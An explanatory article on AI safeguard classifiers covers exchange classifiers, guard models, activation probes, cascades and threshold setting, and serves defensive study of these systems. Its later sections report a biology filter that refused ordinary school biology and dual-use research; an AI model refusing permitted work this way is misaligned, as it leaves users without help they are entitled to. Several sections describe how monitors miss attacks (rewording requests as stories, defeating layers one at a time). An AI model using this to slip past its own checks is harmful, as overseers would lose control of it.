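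That is only partly reassuring, because the second attack damaged the model much less than the first, and an attacker who keeps looking may find one that does even less damage. Neither attack used a disguise that depends on the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how much such a disguise would reduce the model's ability.

### The exchange classifier

Anthropic addressed this with an exchange classifier, which reads both the prompt and the answer. It judges the prompt first, then checks the answer in small batches of tokens as the model writes it, using the whole conversation as context. A disguised answer is easier to recognise alongside the prompt that set up the disguise, and a scattered request often becomes visible once the model starts to reassemble it in its reply. The exchange classifier needed no special training because the existing input classifier worked well when Anthropic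 gave it the answer too. It also stores its calculations on the prompt, so it doesn't have to reprocess the conversation for every batch.

Red-teamers attacked the old and new designs with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. They set the thresholds so that each system refused 0.1% of the WildChat dataset.

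| | Separate input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per million queries | 18.7 | 8.9 |
| Attacks that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Average time to find such an attack | 27 hours | 100 hours |
| Refusals in real traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% |
| Relative cost of the classifiers | 100 | 150 |

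The exchange classifier had less than half as many vulnerabilities per query and refused fewer real requests, though a count of two vulnerabilities is too small to show exactly how much safer it was. The two systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. The authors think this matters little, because the earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

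The difference in the classifiers' size seems more important. The old output classifier was a smaller model than the exchange classifier, and the 2025 experiments had shown that larger classifiers catch more attacks. Some of the improvement may therefore come from using a bigger model rather than from showing it the prompt. The bigger model is also why the new design needs 50% more computing than the old classifiers did. Later versions, which first screen traffic with a check that needs little computing, have cut the classifiers' total to about 1% of Claude's own computing, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

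### Open guard models

Anthropic doesn't publish its classifiers, but developers can download guard models, which are safety classifiers with public weights. Most cover many kinds of harm. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* describes a model with 12 billion parameters that reads text and images and sorts harmful content into 14 fixed categories, from violent crime to false information about elections, with all weapons of mass destruction in a single category. Google's *ShieldGemma* lists a text version in three sizes, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and a newer version for images. Later models include Qwen3Guard, which Qwen (2025) built to grade prompts and answers by level of risk, and a small model for text and images described in Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*.

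A developer can use Llama Guard to filter prompts, outputs, or both. In some of Meta's tests, filtering prompts prevented more harmful answers than filtering outputs did, but it also caused more refusals. An output filter gives the model a chance to answer a risky prompt safely, which suits a model with safe-completion training.

Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of harmful English answers in Meta's in-house test and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones. It caught 43% of harmful answers in seven other languages. The 11% isn't comparable with the 0.38% for Anthropic's first system, because Meta's test counted every category equally, while Anthropic counted extra refusals in ordinary traffic.

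Three evaluations from 2026 compare the guards on shared tests. They mostly report an F1 score, which combines recall (the share of harmful items that the guard catches) with precision (the share of its flags that are correct):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score depends on how much of the test set is harmful. The imaginary filter described earlier caught 9 of 10 harmful requests but also flagged 50 of 9,990 harmless ones, so its F1 is only 0.26. On a test set that was half harmful, the same filter would score about 0.94. F1 scores are useful for ranking guards on the same test, but they don't predict how often a guard will flag harmless requests in live traffic.

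*RealGuard* (2026) and *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) report these average scores for spotting harmful answers:

| Guard model | *RealGuard* tests | *YuFeng-XGuard* tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 64.4% | – |
| ShieldGemma 9B | – | 57.5% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, loose setting | 78.8% | 82.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | 81.3% | – |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | – | 81.8% |

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which compares fifteen guards, reports worse results for Llama Guard 4. The model missed 38% of unaltered harmful requests and 69% of harmful answers. When the testers altered the requests, it missed only 16% of the harmful ones but flagged 24% of the harmless ones, up from 7%. The odd wording seems to have made it more likely to flag any request.

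All three papers introduce their own guard models, so their comparisons may be biased against competitors. The tests also define harm differently, and a guard loses points when it correctly follows its own rules but the test's labels follow different ones. Meta left rival models out of its evaluation for this reason. Even so, a gap of 14 to 17 points between Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard on the same tests is large, and a developer choosing a guard today has little reason to start with the older models.

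### Supplying the policy when the model runs

Disagreements about what counts as harmful matter less if the guard takes the developer's own rules as input. Traditional classifiers learn only from labelled examples, so developers must retrain them whenever the policy changes, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). The gpt-oss-safeguard models, which have 20 and 120 billion parameters, take a policy and the text to judge. They reason about how the policy applies to the text and return a decision, along with reasoning that the developer can inspect. A gaming forum could give the model a rule about cheating, and a review site could give it one about fake reviews.

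OpenAI tested how well this works by giving the models several policies at once and counting a judgement as correct only if it was right under all of them. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model got 46.3% right and the smaller one 43.6%. GPT-5 with reasoning scored 43.2%, and Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which OpenAI based the open models, scored 52.2%. The ordinary gpt-oss models scored about 32%, so the extra training helped considerably. But OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard on complex risks. That favours Anthropic's approach for a narrow subject like chemical weapons, where the rules change slowly and mistakes are serious.

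A guard that follows written instructions may also follow instructions that an attacker puts in the text it judges. Meta warns that such text could manipulate Llama Guard. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make its models break a rule in the system prompt. The smaller safeguard model resisted in 51% of cases, compared with 64% for the gpt-oss model it came from. The test used the safeguard model as a chatbot, which isn't its intended use. The result is a reason to test guards for this weakness, but it doesn't measure how often the weakness would matter in a guard.

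Reasoning also takes time. In some recent launches, OpenAI spent as much as 16% of all its computing on safety reasoning, and it sometimes runs the check alongside the answer to avoid making users wait. For biology and self-harm, it uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the relevant content and sends only that to Safety Reasoner. Newer models are designed to avoid the delay. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) describes one with 1.7 billion parameters that reads the developer's policy but returns only scores between 0 and 1, fast enough for live chat.

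## Cheap screening of all traffic, and what each added layer contributes

A good classifier is expensive to run on all traffic because it is itself a language model and must read every token that passes between the user and the model it protects. Anthropic's first pair of classifiers added almost a quarter to its computing costs, and the exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than that pair. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind warn in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that checking every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost of the service. Nearly all of this computing goes to checking harmless conversations, and the exchange classifier refused fewer than one in 2,500 real requests.

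### Two stages instead of one

In a cascade, a small filter scores all the traffic and passes only the suspicious exchanges to a more accurate classifier that needs more compute. If the first filter can't refuse anything by itself, its false positives use a little extra compute but don't bother users. Its misses matter much more, because those exchanges never reach the second classifier. The developer therefore sets the first filter's threshold low and accepts many false alarms.

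Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade of this kind to guard Claude Opus 4. They trained the second stage from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the first from an internal model about a third of the size and price. They set the first threshold so that the vast majority of the attacks in Anthropic's own red-teaming data would go on to the second stage, which meant escalating about 10% of traffic. If running the second stage on everything costs 1, the cascade costs:

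(1/3 × 100%) + (1 × 10%) = 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43

The first stage uses the cheaper model but accounts for 77% of that total because it processes all traffic. Escalating less traffic would save little, since the total would still be 0.33 if nothing were escalated.

The whole system used 5.4 times less computation than the earlier exchange classifier. The cascade accounted for only part of this reduction, because the updated second-stage classifier alone cut computation threefold. Robustness stayed about the same, and red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries. Nobody in Anthropic's bounty programme found a jailbreak that drew sufficiently detailed answers to all eight target questions, but experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools.

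A first stage that misses too many attacks can make the later stages ineffective. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, first tried a design in which a classifier scored each prompt and only the risky ones got extra protection. The classifier cleared 116 of 300 harmful requests, and those 116 accounted for 73% of all successful attacks. The researchers then removed the classifier and protected every request. Anthropic's first stage has a better chance of catching an attack because it also checks the answer, but any attack it misses still never reaches the second stage.

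### Reading the model's own numbers

To reduce computation further, a developer needs a first stage that adds almost none. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through several dozen blocks of calculation, each of which changes the numbers. These intermediate numbers, called activations, carry information about what the text means. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes them as input. The protected model already calculates the activations to write its answer, so the only extra work is the probe's own arithmetic.

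Anthropic uses a linear probe, the simplest kind. For token *t*, it calculates:

*z*ₜ = *W* · *ψ*ₜ + *b*

*p*ₜ = *σ*(*z*ₜ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*ₜ))

Here *ψ*ₜ is the list of activations from all the blocks, joined together, and *W* holds one weight for each number in the list. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, then adds up the results and a constant, *b*, to get a score, *z*ₜ. The function *σ* turns the score into a probability that the exchange is harmful. A score of 0 gives 0.5, a score of 3 gives about 0.95 and a score of −4 gives about 0.02. Training sets the values of *W* and *b*.

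Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on Google's open model Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier the size of the smaller Gemma 3 4B would need about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), a study of probes that detect malicious prompts, cites a roughly millionfold saving in computation over a separate language model monitor.

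The probe performs well despite its simple formula. Anthropic tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers whose work was not used in training. When every classifier was set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, the attack success rate against the probe was about 1.4%. That was better than the smaller of the cascade's two text classifiers and almost as good as the larger one. Probes that read only some of the blocks did worse. The gain over earlier work seems large, since Anthropic had found in 2025 that linear probes performed about as well as a text classifier 2% of the protected model's size.

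The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, which is a good reason not to let it refuse requests on its own. It also works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so a developer has to train a new probe for each model, whereas a text classifier can guard several models without retraining.

### Training a probe for unfinished answers

A linear probe gives a fresh score at every token, and one odd word can produce a high score in a harmless text. Anthropic therefore trains the probe on the average of the latest 16 scores:

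*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

The average is high only if the probe finds harm across a run of tokens. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens gave worse results. In the live service, Anthropic uses a running average that mixes each new score with the previous average, so that it has to store only one number between tokens.

The second change stops training from pushing the scores of harmless openings towards 0.5. Anthropic gives each token a weight that depends on how suspicious it looks:

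loss = Σₜ *w*ₜ × BCE(*y*, *σ*(*z̄*ₜ))

*w*ₜ = e^(*z̄*ₜ/*τ*) / Σₛ e^(*z̄*ₛ/*τ*)

As before, BCE is the penalty for a wrong prediction and *y* is the label. The weights add up to 1, and *τ* controls how much of that weight goes to the highest-scoring tokens. When *τ* is near 0, only the highest-scoring token counts, and when it is very large, all tokens count equally. Anthropic set it to 1.

Suppose an answer has three scored positions, with averages of −4, −4 and 3. The third gets 99.8% of the weight. If the answer is harmful, the total penalty is about 0.06, even though the probe rated the first two positions harmless. With equal weights the penalty would be about 2.7, nearly all of it because the probe didn't flag the first two positions, before anything harmful had appeared. If the answer is harmless, the same scores get a penalty of about 3.0, because most of the weight falls on the false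 alarm at the third position.

This suits unfinished answers because the probe incurs almost no penalty for scoring a harmless opening as harmless, even if the answer later turns dangerous, provided that its score rises when that happens. A confident false alarm incurs a large penalty wherever it occurs, which matches the live service, where a single flag cuts off the rest of the reply. Averaging and weighting each improved the probe, and combining them worked best. The combination also did better than the method from Anthropic's first system, which gradually replaced each score with the highest so far.

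### Anthropic's production system

The system that Cunningham and colleagues recommend for real use combines a probe with a text classifier. The probe watches every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to an exchange classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores:

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

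If the probe gives a suspicion score of 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.25. A strongly negative classifier score can therefore outweigh a mildly positive probe score, but the probe's score still counts after escalation.

Anthropic ran the system through December 2025 as a shadow deployment, in which it scored real requests without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. Since the probe uses almost no compute, the cascade should use about 0.055 of the compute of a full check, roughly an eighth of the 0.43 for the cascade with two text classifiers. Anthropic's measurements, shown below as relative compute, agree with this estimate.

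| System | Relative cost | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

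Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. Nobody found a jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

The evidence for lower compute use is strong, but the evidence for better robustness is much weaker. At the first system's rate of 18.7 vulnerabilities per million queries, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The difference between 5.1 and 8.8 per million means very little with counts this small. But the conditions for the two cascades favoured the attackers. Anthropic gave them sample questions with the grading criteria and raised the top reward to $35,000. It also replaced four of the eight target questions, which makes the comparison with the earlier systems less exact. The results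 suggest that Anthropic greatly reduced the classifiers' compute use without any visible loss of protection.

### OpenAI's topic filter

The first tier of the system OpenAI described for GPT-5 uses small, fast classifiers to choose what a reasoning model checks. These classifiers identify only whether content is related to biology, which is easier than detecting jailbreak attempts, as Anthropic's first stage does.

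A small model can recognise a subject more easily than a harmful purpose, and a false claim of permission doesn't change the subject. A topic filter should therefore miss fewer attacks than a small model that tries to judge harm, although disguised wording could still fool it. However, a biology filter would also send harmless requests, such as all biology homework, to the tier that uses more compute. This is manageable if few users ask about biology. A topic filter would work less well for cyber misuse, because harmful requests there resemble ordinary programming, which is a large share of what people use these models for.

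When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it began monitoring all traffic in which the model uses software tools, "with significant compute cost", according to its *Safety overview* (2026). This monitoring looks for misbehaviour by the model itself rather than harmful requests from users, but it shows that a developer will use the extra compute for a fuller check than light screening when it considers the risk serious enough.

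### What Google discloses

Google has put probes into the versions of Gemini that the public uses, to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues describe the research behind them, which studied Gemini 2.5 Flash and looked only at prompts. Their cascade uses two thresholds:

- If the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, the request goes through.
- If the score is between the thresholds, a language model reads the prompt and decides.
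- If the score is at or above the upper threshold, the system flags the request without asking the language model.

The probe can therefore classify clearly harmful and clearly harmless exchanges on its own, and only the uncertain ones need a second check. Anthropic's design instead runs a second check on every suspicious exchange.

Google compared the designs using a weighted error rate, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a text classifier, had an error of 2.04%, compared with 2.64% for the best-supported probe and 6.18% for a simple linear probe. A cascade that sent 8% of prompts to Flash had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, and one cascade beat Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlap considerably, so the saving is better established than the improvement in accuracy.

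Probes did badly on inputs unlike those in their training data. The simple linear probe missed 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts because it averaged its scores over the whole prompt, so a short harmful passage barely affected the result. Google's improved probe, trained only on short prompts, missed 3%. It averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Training an older design on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute.

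Attackers can still evade screening by rewording their requests. When another model rewrote the attacks as stories, the improved probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

### A probe with a memory

The newest published results come from Reflection AI, which develops a model called Beam. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with about 350,000 parameters that reads the activations from a single block. Unlike Anthropic's probe, from which it differs mainly in this respect, it keeps a small memory that it updates at every token, so each score can depend on earlier parts of the conversation.

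Its training labels are also more precise. A language model divided each conversation into requests, actions and explanations, then labelled each passage as harmful or harmless and left uncertain ones unlabelled. The probe can then learn to flag a harmful request but not the refusal that follows it. Results kept improving with more data, up to about a million labelled passages. Anthropic's linear probe, which had no memory and a single label per exchange, stopped improving after a quarter of its training data.

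Reflection AI set the threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a set of test conversations reserved for that purpose. On new conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, against 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text. This gap overstates how well the probe would stop attackers, because the two methods were about equally good at detecting that a session contained harm somewhere (94.1% for the probe and 92.6% for Kimi K3). The probe was better at locating the harm within the session. It was also trained on labels from the same process that produced the test's correct answers, whereas Kimi K3 was given only a written policy. On single requests outside a longer session, text classifiers did better when the test allowed few false positives.

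The researchers also replayed attacks that had already succeeded against Beam. With the probe, 0.56% of all attempts succeeded undetected, compared with 8.27% that succeeded without it. But at least one attack still got through for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks. The attackers had developed their prompts without feedback from the probe, and attackers who could test against it would probably find more attacks that get through.

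A probe needs little computation, but it can still slow a model's output. Alfano and colleagues held back each token until the probe had scored it. With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe on the same four processors as Beam reduced output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Adding a fifth processor for the probe cut the loss in output to 0.6%.

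A developer may also improve a probe by changing what the model reads. *Prompted to Discriminate* found that adding a short instruction to classify the input made malicious prompts easier for probes to detect, even on tests unlike the training data. Most of the improvement came from asking the model to classify at all. Naming the criterion in the instruction helped mainly when the probe had to keep false positives low. The tests used single messages, so it is unclear how well this works for long sessions with software tools.

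### When two layers miss the same attacks

A two-stage cascade saves money, but an attack gets through if either stage misses it, because the system refuses only when the first stage escalates the exchange and the second classifies it as harmful. If each stage independently misses 10% of attacks, 19% get through (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). Adding layers that can each block an attack alone gives more protection, because the attacker has to get past all of them.

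If two such layers each miss 10% of attacks, and their misses are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. Real layers tend to find the same attacks difficult. If each layer misses a share *p* of attacks, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that gets past both is:

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the share for independent layers, and the second is the extra overlap. With *p* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.5, the result is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

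| Correlation between misses | Attacks that get past both layers | Share of the first layer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Correlation matters even more when each layer misses few attacks. Two independent layers that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss one in 10,000. If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, they would together miss about one in 200, fifty times as many. A developer who multiplies the miss rates of several layers can greatly overestimate the protection they give.

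Classifiers are likely to miss the same attacks if they have similar training data, come from similar models or read the same text. Anthropic's probe and its text classifiers were trained on the same exchanges, but the probe reads activations instead of text. Cunningham and colleagues compared how the classifiers ranked a set of jailbreak attempts by suspiciousness, and found that the probe's ranking agreed less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' rankings agreed with each other.

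Accordingly, averaging the probe's score with the larger text classifier's score stopped many more attacks than either did alone, while adding the smaller text classifier to the larger one helped only modestly. The researchers chose the best mixture for each pair using the test data itself, which makes the results look slightly better than they should, but equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the text classifier. The agreement they measured is between rankings, so it can't replace *ρ* in the formula, but it does support adding a layer that works differently before adding another of the same kind.

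### An experiment with input and output layers

Bayoumi and colleagues measured how much individual layers add, and whether the benefit lasts when an attacker keeps trying. They tested two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 300 harmful requests from HarmBench. None of their defences involved training, so anyone who runs a model could add them.

Two of the defences change the prompt. A self-reminder follows the user's message with a note telling the model to decline harmful requests. Spotlighting puts markers around the message and tells the model to treat everything between them as data, not as instructions. Five other ways of changing the prompt did worse than these two on both models.

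The layered defence applies spotlighting and a reminder to every prompt, then checks every answer. The same model does this check in a new conversation that contains only its answer and an instruction to look for harm. If it finds any, the system replaces the answer with a refusal. Leaving out the attacker's prompt prevents it from directly influencing the check, but the attacker can still try to get a harmful answer that looks harmless.

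The researchers tested each defence first with one fixed prompt per request, then with another language model as the attacker. The attacker had up to ten attempts at each request, saw the replies and revised its prompts. A separate classifier decided whether each answer was harmful. The attack success rates were:

| Defence | Qwen, one fixed prompt | Qwen, up to ten attempts | Llama, one fixed prompt | Llama, up to ten attempts |
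|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The layered defence had the lowest rate in every column, though on Llama its lead over the self-reminder under repeated attack was small and could be due to chance. The fixed test could also mislead a developer choosing between defences. On Llama, spotlighting and the self-reminder looked equally good with one prompt, but after ten attempts spotlighting had failed on almost twice as many requests as the self-reminder. Bayoumi and colleagues suggest that an attacker can more easily persuade a model to stop treating a message as data than to abandon a safety obligation.

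To measure each layer's contribution, the researchers also judged the answers that the output check had suppressed. In the fixed test on Qwen, 20.3% of attacks succeeded with spotlighting alone. Adding the reminder reduced this to 18.3%, and adding the output check reduced it to 9.7%. On Llama, the figures were 7.0%, 6.0% and 4.0%. Most of the improvement over spotlighting alone came from the output check, and the reminder added little. On Qwen, however, the two prompt changes provided most of the total protection, reducing the rate from 34.0% to 18.3%.

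The researchers attribute the small gain from a second input defence to overlapping failures. Both input defences depend on the model following an added instruction, and 73% of the requests that defeated spotlighting under repeated attack on Qwen also defeated the self-reminder. But the self-reminder failed on 60.3% of all requests, so chance alone would produce an overlap of about 60%, and the implied correlation is only about 0.3. The measurement was also noisy, since about a quarter of the individual results changed when the researchers repeated an attack on 100 requests with a different random seed. The two-point gain from adding the self-reminder is more direct evidence that the input defences duplicate each other.

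Most of the attacker's advantage came from having more attempts. Without seeing any replies, the attacker still defeated the layered defence on 41 of 100 requests, compared with 48 when it could read them. Replies can help more if they show which layer blocked a request, because an attacker can then defeat the layers one at a time, as McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) showed in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*.

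Ten independent attempts with a 9.7% chance each would succeed about 64% of the time, well above the 45.0% that the attacker achieved on Qwen, so some requests evidently stayed hard however often the attacker tried. Successful prompts also transferred poorly, with only 7% of those that beat a defended Qwen working on a single try against Llama behind the same defence.

The layered defence also increased refusals of harmless requests. On 250 safe but dangerous-sounding prompts from XSTest, it raised refusals from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. Refusals of the matching unsafe prompts rose by only 1.5 points on each model. The output check caused only 16 of the 49 mistaken refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama, so most of the problem came from changing the prompts. An output check alone might offer a better trade-off, but the experiment didn't test this.

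It is uncertain how far these results apply to large hosted services. The models were small, and the output check depended on the model's ability to recognise harm in its own writing, which may be why the layered defence held up much better on Llama than on Qwen. Which layer matters more can also change when the input layer is a trained classifier. In one test of Anthropic's early prototype, the input classifier removed far more attacks than the output classifier, though the output classifier still caught three-quarters of those that remained.

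## Setting the blocking threshold: missed attacks against false alarms

Lowering a filter's threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. To reduce both errors at once, the developer needs a classifier whose scores for harmful and harmless text overlap less.

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. With invented error rates, three thresholds for the same classifier might give these results:

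| Threshold | Harmful exchanges caught | Harmless exchanges flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 500 (0.005%) | 14% |
| Middle | 95 | 5,000 (0.05%) | 1.9% |
| Low | 99 | 50,000 (0.5%) | 0.2% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle stops 15 more attacks and blocks 4,500 more harmless requests, or 300 for each extra attack stopped. Lowering it from middle to low stops only 4 more attacks and blocks another 45,000 harmless requests, or 11,250 for each extra attack stopped. Blocking that many harmless requests may be reasonable to prevent help with a pandemic weapon, but it would be absurd for spam.

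### Why most flags are mistakes

In the middle row, the filter catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags one harmless exchange in 2,000. Few people would call that a bad filter, yet about 98% of its flags are wrong:

correct flags / all flags = 95 / (95 + 5,000) = 1.9%

The false-positive rate in this example is realistic, since Anthropic's probe-based system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. The number of harmful exchanges is a guess, and if there were only 10, about one flag in 500 would be correct.

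A developer that automatically banned every flagged account would ban about 53 innocent users for each guilty one, if every flag came from a different account. Waiting for several flags would help if the filter's mistakes were random, because a user with 100 harmless exchanges would have about a one in 50,000 chance of getting three or more. But a filter that wrongly flags one virology question will probably wrongly flag the next one too, so a virologist can collect flags as quickly as an attacker. A single flag is better grounds for a minor, reversible step, such as stopping one answer, than for a ban.

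Reviewing the 5,095 flags by hand would take about 425 hours at five minutes each. If the 10 million exchanges were one day's traffic, the developer would need more than 50 full-time reviewers, who would spend nearly all their time on harmless conversations.

Reviewers may also be unable to tell what a user intends. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reports that Anthropic found about 35 potentially concerning biology research efforts in 30 days of activity. The people in the five case studies were working scientists who had got around regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. Anthropic blocked multiple accounts but could not be certain whether the users meant harm or were doing legitimate research.

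### Calibrating on ordinary conversations

A classifier's score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance of harm, so the developer can't choose a threshold from the scores alone. Anthropic starts with the share of ordinary conversations it is willing to refuse. For several of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested, that share was 0.1% of WildChat. To refuse 0.1% of a sample of 10,000 conversations, the developer would sort the scores and put the threshold just below the tenth highest. Using the same refusal rate for different classifiers also allows a fair comparison of how many attacks each one stops.

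The sample has to be large, because with only ten conversations above the threshold, chance could easily make the measured rate wrong by a third. The sample also has to resemble the traffic the filter will process, and WildChat does so only roughly. Two of Anthropic's systems each refused 0.1% of WildChat, but one refused nearly twice as much real traffic as the other.

Developers can check the calibration on live traffic through shadow deployment, which Anthropic used for its probe-based system. They only count how many real requests the classifier would have blocked, so a badly chosen threshold doesn't affect users.

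This count is a good estimate of the false-positive rate because harmful requests are so rare that nearly every flag is a mistake. For the same reason, it is almost useless for estimating missed attacks. If the filter in the example caught 50 harmful exchanges instead of 95, its flag rate would fall by less than 0.0005 percentage points, too little to notice. Developers have to estimate misses from red-teaming, where they know which requests are attacks.

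### The safety margin

Developers sometimes block harmless requests on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) divides requests into four groups: clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely harmless but close to the line, and clearly harmless. The filter is meant to block the first two, but Anthropic also blocks the third as what it calls a safety margin.

Setting the threshold below the point where dangerous content begins leaves a margin for errors in the scores. If the developer sets it exactly at that point, any dangerous request that scores slightly too low gets through. With the lower threshold, the filter still blocks that request. An attacker then has to make a request look unrelated to the dangerous subject, which is harder than making it look innocent.

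Anthropic counts a block inside the margin as a false positive, but not a block on dual-use work, because the filter is meant to stop such work. A toxicologist with a legitimate question may therefore be refused an answer without the refusal counting toward the company's error rate. The dual-use group is large because so much medical research involves dangerous material. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom.

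### Fable 5's biology filter

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had an unusually wide safety margin. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which is available only to approved users, but with stronger safeguards. Anthropic's filters for earlier models had blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. The company was no longer certain this was enough, partly because it worried about well-funded attackers and partly because the new models could do more real laboratory science. In one test, they did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This skill is used in gene therapy, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

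Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. When the filter flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said at launch that the new filters together triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It also said it had wanted to release the model soon "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards".

Complaints began almost immediately. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, reported the next day that customers were getting refusals to harmless questions. seconds0.pages.dev's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a small outside test that put 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a public collection of exam questions, to Fable 5 through Anthropic's coding tool:

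| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. Fable 5 blocked one about natural selection in giraffes and another about how muscles recover after exercise. The test is too small to establish that the filter blocked school biology more often than virology. If the four unblocked questions had been spread at random among the questions in those two subjects, all four would have been about virology about 5% of the time. But the filter blocked all 15 school biology questions, which is strong evidence that it blocked most school biology and is consistent with what Anthropic said it had done.

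### The August and September updates

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced a narrower biology filter. It had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, generated new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Anthropic expected the greatest improvement on everyday health questions, such as interpreting lab results, and on school and university biology. It also expected clinicians to get more help. The filter still blocked Fable from answering questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, which now went to Claude Opus 5 instead. The company acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

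Total fallbacks can fall without helping every group of users. Suppose the launch filter caused 1,000 fallbacks a day, 900 on everyday questions and 100 on professional research. If the new filter causes 50 on everyday questions and still causes 100 on research, the total has fallen by 85% but the researchers are no better off. Anthropic has also described the figure in two different ways. The August post applies it to all biology-related fallbacks, while *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September announcement of the next version, applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The second description is narrower and fits better with the continued blocks on research.

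Fable 5.1 came with a similar change to the cybersecurity filter. Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives, and elsewhere in the same announcement described this as about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Some of that reduction came from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for security flaws in source code, which the earlier filter blocked. The rule change helps people who defend software, but it isn't evidence that the classifier got better at telling attacks from defence.

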